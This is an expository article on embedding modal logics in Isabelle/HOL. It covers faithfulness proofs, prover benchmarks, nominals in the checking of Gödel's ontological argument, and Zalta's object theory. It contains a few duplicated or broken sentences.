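⟨all worlds, R₀, V₀⟩, w ⊨ φ   ↔   φᵐ w           for all w
```

Both proofs take one line, an induction on φ followed by automatic simplification. In the minimal case, an atom a is true at w in both embeddings exactly when V₀ a w holds. For a negation, the induction hypothesis says that φ and φᵐ agree at w, so their negations agree too. For □φ, the deep embedding requires φ to be true at every v with R₀ w v. The induction hypothesis covers every world, so this is equivalent to φᵐ holding at every such v, which is the definition of the minimal box.

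The second theorem must include R₀ and V₀ because φᵐ has no arguments for a relation or a valuation. Deep validity means truth for all W, R and V, whereas the corresponding minimal statement, ∀w. φᵐ w, covers only one unspecified relation and valuation. Isabelle cannot prove the two equivalent, because in a HOL model where R₀ is reflexive, the minimal version of □p → p is true at every world, although the formula is not valid in K.

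In practice this does little harm. A proof that assumes nothing about R₀ and V₀ works for every relation and valuation, so a formula proved in the minimal embedding is valid in K. But this inference is an argument about HOL proofs in general, and the 2025 theory does not formalise it.

Benzmüller suggests that such proofs could replace or complement the pen-and-paper ones for other logics. He published the Isabelle files, so anyone can check the proofs by rerunning them.

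### How well the three versions work

The three embeddings agree on what is valid, but they give the provers formulas of very different sizes. Besides the minimal and deep versions, Benzmüller's test on 38 valid and five invalid statements covered the maximal one. The valid statements included steps in axiomatic proofs and correspondences between schemata and frame conditions. The preprint and the published paper differ in one number:

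| Embedding | Proved, preprint | Proved, published | Refuted, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal shallow | 36 of 38 | 36 of 38 | 5 of 5 |
| Maximal shallow | 34 of 38 | 34 of 38 | 4 of 5 |
| Deep | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 5 of 5 |

Benzmüller ran the two rounds on different computers and with different versions of Isabelle, and in the published round he gave the provers 30 seconds instead of 60. Any of these changes could have caused the deep version to lose its one proof.

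The counts include proofs that the external provers found but Isabelle's own trusted methods could not reconstruct. The published round had two of these for the minimal version, four for the maximal and two for the deep. Subtracting them leaves 34, 30 and 30 checked proofs, so the minimal version still has the most, but the maximal version no longer has more than the deep one. In the preprint, Benzmüller calls the experiments "not yet conclusive" because the logic and most of the examples are simple.

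The hardest goals concerned the Löb axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which belongs to the logic where □ means "it is provable that". The axiom holds for all φ exactly when R is transitive and has no infinite chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. In the minimal version, the provers derived the axiom from these two conditions. They also used the axiom to prove that there are no infinite chains and that R is irreflexive, but they failed on both goals that required deriving transitivity. In the deep version, they proved none of the Löb goals.

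A proof of transitivity needs a well-chosen φ. Fix a world w and let φ be

λx. R w x ∧ (∀y. R x y → R w y),

The Löb axiom implies that accessibility is transitive. To prove this, fix a world w and let φ be true at a world x exactly when x is accessible from w and so is everything accessible from x. Take any x accessible from w and suppose □φ is true at x. Then φ holds at every y accessible from x, so every such y is accessible from w, which means that φ holds at x. So □(□φ → φ) is true at w, and by the Löb axiom □φ is too. Everything accessible from a world accessible from w is therefore accessible from w itself. For deriving reflexivity from schema T, the simpler property λv. R w v was enough. Benzmüller attributes the provers' failures to the difficulty of finding complex terms like φ.

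The published paper adds a test with ten modal formulas. For each formula, the tools had to determine which combinations of the schemata T, B and 4 make it valid. That gives 80 problems for each embedding, and Benzmüller posed them both with the schemata and with the matching frame conditions. With the minimal embedding and frame conditions, the tools solved all 80. Nitpick either refuted the formula or reported that it had no finite countermodel, and in the latter cases Sledgehammer always proved it. With the deep embedding, Nitpick gave some apparently contradictory answers, depending on whether Isabelle had simplified the problem first, and Benzmüller did not explain them.

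### First-order modal logic and uncountable domains

In July 2026, Benzmüller and Kirchner's *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* extended the machine-checked proofs to modal logic with quantifiers over individuals. The proofs assume constant domains, meaning every world has the same individuals. The paper also packages the minimal embedding as a locale, an Isabelle context with named parameters. These parameters are the set of worlds, the accessibility relation, the interpretation of the relation symbols and the assignment of individuals to variables. A theorem outside the locale can quantify over them, which was impossible with the constants R₀ and V₀. This makes it possible to state full faithfulness in Isabelle, which means that a deep formula is valid exactly when its minimal version is valid for every choice of parameters.

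Variables make this harder to prove. In the deep embedding, ∃x φ is true under an assignment g if some individual d makes φ true once g is changed to send x to d. In the minimal embedding g is fixed, so the quantifier cannot change it. Instead, it ranges over the variables themselves and substitutes them for x:

(∃x φ)ᵐ  :=  λw. ∃y. (φ with y in place of x)ᵐ w

Substituting y for x directly in ∃y r(x, y) would give ∃y r(y, y), which has a different meaning, so the bound y must be renamed first. Benzmüller and Kirchner had to develop machinery for this that the propositional theory did not need.

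There are only as many variables as natural numbers, so g assigns only countably many individuals to them. If the domain is uncountable, like the real numbers, g leaves some individuals without a variable. Suppose r holds only between one such individual and itself. Then ∃x r(x, x) is true in the deep embedding and false in the minimal one. The induction therefore proves agreement only when the deep quantifiers range over just the individuals that g assigns to variables.

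The downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem closes this gap. By this theorem, every model has a countable submodel in which the same formulas are true, at each world and for all individuals in the submodel. To construct it, we start with a countable set of individuals and a countable set of worlds from the original model. Whenever ∃x φ is true at one of these worlds, we add an individual that makes φ true. Whenever ◇φ is true, we add an accessible world where φ is true. Each round adds only countably many individuals and worlds, because there are countably many formulas and each has finitely many free variables. These additions may require further witnesses, so we repeat the process and take the union of all the rounds, which is still countable and contains every required witness.

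If φ fails in some uncountable model, we can include the world where it fails and the values of its free variables in the starting sets, so that φ also fails in the countable part. Since φ has only finitely many free variables, infinitely many others remain, so every individual in that part can be the value of some variable. The minimal embedding therefore has a countermodel too. Benzmüller and Kirchner formalised the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem for constant-domain modal models in about 350 lines of Isabelle. They know of no earlier formalisation for this kind of model.

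The theorem does not directly cover the quantifiers used in most applications. Those range over individuals rather than variables, so uncountable domains are not a problem, but their faithfulness still rests on the pen-and-paper proofs. The theorem also does not cover varying domains, and so excludes actualist quantifiers, which range over what exists at a given world. Benzmüller and Kirchner plan to add these by letting the value of a variable depend on the world, and they expect most of their proofs to carry over. The language also lacks an equality symbol and has only one box operator. The 2025 and 2026 theories contain no machine-checked faithfulness proofs for conditional, deontic or public announcement logics.

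## Limits that come from higher-order logic itself

### Proofs that name a world

The proof that schema T requires a reflexive R replaced φ with λv. R w v, a property of worlds that no modal formula expresses. This caused no problem because the theorem was about R. Such properties matter more when the object logic itself quantifies over propositions or properties, as in Gödel's argument, because in the embedding those quantifiers also range over nominals such as λu. u = w, which is true only at w.

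Modal collapse, the principle that φ → □φ holds for every φ, gives a short example. Fix a world w and let φ be λu. u = w. Then:

```
(φ → □φ) w
  =  φ w → (∀v. R w v → φ v)
  =  w = w → (∀v. R w v → v = w)
```

In HOL, modal collapse (φ → □φ for every proposition φ) applies to the proposition "being at w", which is true only at w. Since it is true at w, it must be true at every world accessible from w, so no other world is accessible from w. This conclusion holds in every HOL model of modal collapse, but modal collapse does not imply it in the modal logic alone. Suppose there are two worlds, each accessible from itself and from the other, and only two propositions, one true at both worlds and one false at both. These two propositions are enough to interpret negation, conjunction, □ and the quantifiers over propositions, and φ → □φ holds for both of them, even though each world has access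 to the other. HOL excludes this model because the model lacks the proposition "being at w".

Propositional and first-order modal logics do not have this problem. A countermodel to a first-order modal formula specifies the worlds, the accessibility relation, the individuals and where each predicate is true. Adding sets of worlds to the available propositions cannot change the formula's truth value, because none of its quantifiers range over them. So any formula proved in HOL is valid in the modal logic, even if the proof uses a nominal. If a formula does quantify over propositions, an added set can make a true "for every φ" false.

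### Checking the proofs of Gödel's argument

Benzmüller and Dana Scott's 2025 study of Gödel's argument could have had this problem, because automatic provers found its proofs and a theorem's statement does not show which terms were substituted in its proof. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller describes a program that reads the recorded proofs and examines the terms substituted for propositions, properties and sets of properties. The program accepts a term only if it can build it from the modal connectives, the quantifiers and the vocabulary of the argument. It rejects equations between worlds, references to a particular world and direct uses of R. It accepts □φ, even though the definition of □ contains R, because □ is a connective of the modal language.

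The study's Isabelle files contain 427 facts, including axioms and definitions. The program certified 313 of them and found no nominals in those. In 112 of the other 114, it rejected terms that a prover had introduced for internal use, such as a name for a world already known to exist. The last two contained x ∈ {a}, from Isabelle's library, where the modal language would have x = a. All 114 now have new proofs that the program certifies. It also certified all 294 proofs in the Lean version of the study.

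These figures depend on which substitutions the program counts. An earlier version of the article reported 403 certified facts and 24 others, because the program skipped lemmas that the automatic provers had left in the files. Benzmüller calls the distinction between the argument's substitutions and the prover's machinery "a judgement and not a theorem", and nobody has validated it independently of the program. The Lean proofs depend less on this distinction because they state their substitutions explicitly.

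The check also led to a better theorem. The study had reported that, for one version of the argument with mixed quantifiers, the possible existence of a God-like being requires a symmetric accessibility relation. Benzmüller found a proof without symmetry that used the property "being accessible from w", which the program rejected. He then found a simpler proof in K that stays within the modal language.

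### What a certificate shows

The two-world model does not show that nominals ever make an extra sentence of the modal language provable, since "only w is accessible from w" is not a sentence of that language. Benzmüller therefore constructed an example in that language, which states that at every world some atom is true, though not necessarily the same atom at each. A proposition p is an atom if it is true at some world and no proposition is true at some of the worlds where p is true and false at others. The modal language of Gödel's argument can express this because it has quantifiers over propositions and an equality sign.

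The sentence is easy to prove in HOL. For any world w, the nominal λu. u = w is true only at w, so for every proposition q it entails either q or ¬q.

The sentence is false in a model whose worlds are all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, each accessible from every world, and whose only allowed propositions are those that depend on finitely many initial digits. "The third digit is 1" is allowed, but "being the sequence 000…" is not, because it depends on every digit. The modal operations and quantifiers, applied to allowed propositions, yield only allowed propositions. If an allowed proposition p is true somewhere and depends only on the first n digits, it is true at some worlds where digit n + 1 is 0 and at others where that digit is 1, so "digit n + 1 is 1" divides it. The model therefore has no atoms, and the sentence is false at every world.

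Benzmüller also proved a soundness theorem for restricted models like this one. If a proof uses only terms of the modal language as propositions or properties, its conclusion holds in every restricted model that satisfies its assumptions, so the sentence about atoms has no such proof.

This condition is stricter than the original check, which looked only at substitutions. Benzmüller had conjectured that a nominal elsewhere in a proof could not help the proof succeed. Björn Lindheim, using a system of AI agents, refuted this by proving the sentence about atoms with a proof that the program accepted. Benzmüller corrected the program, but moving the nominal to another place produced a second proof that passed. He then added a mode that examines every term used as a proposition or property. This mode rejected four more of the study's original proofs but accepts their replacements.

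If a proof passes the stricter check, its certificate therefore guarantees that the theorem holds in the restricted models as well as in HOL's own, but it does not supply a derivation in a modal proof system. A rejection is inconclusive, because the program rejects some terms that have an equivalent in the modal language. Nitpick cannot resolve the question either. It searches only models that contain all the nominals, so it will never refute a statement whose only proofs use nominals, and someone has to construct a restricted model by other means.

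### The three open questions

Benzmüller and Scott had left three questions open. Two were about versions of Gödel's argument with repaired definitions. For each version, they asked whether the possible existence of a God-like being implies its necessary existence in S4, where the accessibility relation R need not be symmetric. For one version, they also asked whether each being has only one essence. The third question was whether a God-like being necessarily exists in S4 in Scott's version if Gödel's axiom on conjunctions replaces the assumption that being God-like is positive.

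The answer to all three is yes, even in K. The proof uses the conjunction axiom, by which having all the properties in a collection of positive properties is itself positive. The collection may vary from world to world. Suppose no God-like being exists at w. Choose a collection that is empty at every world without a God-like being and contains both "God-like" and "not God-like" at every other world. Everything has all the properties in an empty collection, and nothing has two contradictory properties, so a thing has all the properties in this collection at a world exactly when no God-like being exists there.

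At w the collection is empty, so all its members are trivially positive. By the axiom, "there is no God-like being" is positive at w. This property necessarily implies "not God-like", which must then be positive too. But being God-like is also positive, and a property and its negation cannot both be positive. This contradiction shows that a God-like being exists at every world.

Benzmüller found this use of the empty collection too easy to be convincing, so he restricted the axiom to collections with at least two different members. The answers remain yes, but one repaired version of Gödel's argument needs a further change to its definitions, because otherwise the restricted axiom allows a model in which a God-like being is not even possible. The restriction also excludes less than it seems to. Lindheim later proved, without nominals, that the restricted and unrestricted axioms are equivalent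 in the other repaired version and in the one with changed definitions, given their remaining axioms.

The work began after Benzmüller suggested in a July 2026 talk that AI systems might help with the open questions. Proofs of the S4 questions followed within a day, but he did not circulate them because they seemed to depend on nominals. He developed the Lean formalisation, the checking program and parts of the Isabelle formalisation with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped draft the article. He does not attribute individual proofs to Claude. Isabelle and Lean check the theorems regardless of who found them, but they do not verify the checking program, which Benzmüller tests on about ninety sample terms in each system.

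### Object theory

Edward Zalta's object theory, the basis of his *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*, is harder to embed than modal logic. In this theory, ordinary objects exemplify properties in the usual sense, while abstract objects can also encode them, meaning that the properties help constitute the object. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes being a detective but does not exemplify it, since no such detective exists. For any condition on properties, the theory has an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

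This principle conflicts with a basic feature of HOL, which is that any condition on x defines a function. Suppose properties are represented as functions on all objects. Then there is a property K of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and the theory provides an abstract object a that encodes only K. If a exemplifies K, it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so a does not exemplify K. But if a does not exemplify K, it encodes a property it does not exemplify and therefore exemplifies K.

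Kirchner and colleagues avoid this contradiction with a model inspired by Peter Aczel's work. It starts from a set of basic elements, some of which are the ordinary objects. Properties are functions on these elements, and abstract objects are sets of properties. Each abstract object has a basic element as its proxy. It encodes the properties it contains and exemplifies the properties that are true of its proxy. There are more sets of properties than basic elements, so some abstract objects share a proxy and therefore exemplify the same properties. The condition that defines K can be true of one abstract object and false of another with the same proxy, so no function on the basic elements represents that condition.

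The model may validate statements that do not follow from Zalta's axioms. For example, if propositions are functions from worlds to truth values, any two necessarily equivalent propositions are identical, but object theory does not identify them. Kirchner and colleagues call such results "artifactual theorems". Propositional S5 does not have this problem because its axioms are complete for its possible-worlds models. Nobody had proved a comparable theorem for object theory and the Aczel models.

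Their solution is an abstraction layer. They first use the model's definitions to prove the axioms and inference rules of object theory in Isabelle. Later proofs use only these axioms and rules and never unfold the definitions. This keeps facts about the model out of the proofs, provided object theory itself allows the layer's rules. The nominal check, by contrast, examines proofs after the provers have found them.

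The model can still be used to find theorems. Object theory requires at least two worlds and two basic elements, which make four combinations. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign truth values to these combinations, so the model contains at least 16 properties. Zalta had previously claimed only that there are at least six. A fact about the model need not follow from the axioms, but Kirchner and colleagues found a proof within object theory that there are at least 16.

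The embedding also exposed a paradox in object theory. Earlier versions of the theory had blocked K by forbidding encoding formulas in definitions of properties, but the ban did not cover formulas inside definite descriptions, such as "the y that …". Let G be a property that everything exemplifies, and consider the condition "the y that is identical to x and encodes a property it does not exemplify has G". If x encodes such a property, the description refers to x and the condition is true. Otherwise the description refers to nothing, and the condition is false in object theory. The condition is therefore true of the same objects as the one that defines K, and it leads to the same contradiction.

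Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017) report in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* that the known paradox returns when one simply adds complex terms to the theory's principle for forming relations. The repair uses free logic, which allows terms that denote nothing. Encoding formulas may now appear in any definition of a property, but the paradoxical definitions do not denote properties.

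### The objection that this is monism in disguise

LogiKEy offers many object logics, but it embeds them all in classical HOL. In their chapter on teaching logic, Benzmüller and colleagues consider the objection that this is hidden monism, with classical logic as the one real logic behind the others.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply more fully in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, where they distinguish a foundation, which its supporters present as the correct logic, from a methodology, which leaves the choice of logic open. They use HOL because its semantics is simple and its automation is mature, and they call this choice "not constitutive" of LogiKEy. Early studies used the proof assistant Rocq instead, and an embedded logic can itself serve as the metalogic for another. They cite the paradox in object theory as an example of what one can find by studying a logic from outside.

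The reply answers the charge that LogiKEy declares classical logic to be the only correct one. It is less convincing to an intuitionist, who rejects the law of excluded middle in the metalogic too. Benzmüller and Paulson's embedding of intuitionistic logic does not make excluded middle a theorem of that logic, but the provers may still use classical reasoning about its models, for instance by assuming that a formula is either true or not true at a given world. An intuitionist need not accept such a proof. A derivation in an intuitionistic proof system would convince them, but the embedding does not produce one, and the usual argument that one must exist is also classical.

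Adding another layer of embedding does not remove HOL's classical reasoning, because HOL is still the underlying metalogic. Replacing HOL with a constructive metalogic, such as the core of Rocq, would remove it, but would also change the embedded logics. In the embedding of K, for example, ⌊¬¬φ → φ⌋ unfolds to ∀w. ¬¬(φ w) → φ w. This is provable in HOL by its classical rules, but not in a constructive metalogic for arbitrary φ. The same definitions would therefore give a weaker logic than K, and faithfulness would need a new proof.

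Benzmüller and colleagues warn that proof assistants can hide assumptions such as excluded middle and the axiom of choice. Isabelle/HOL makes both assumptions. A critic who rejects either assumption could in principle use the method with a different metalogic, but would lose Sledgehammer and Nitpick, which produced most of the results so far.
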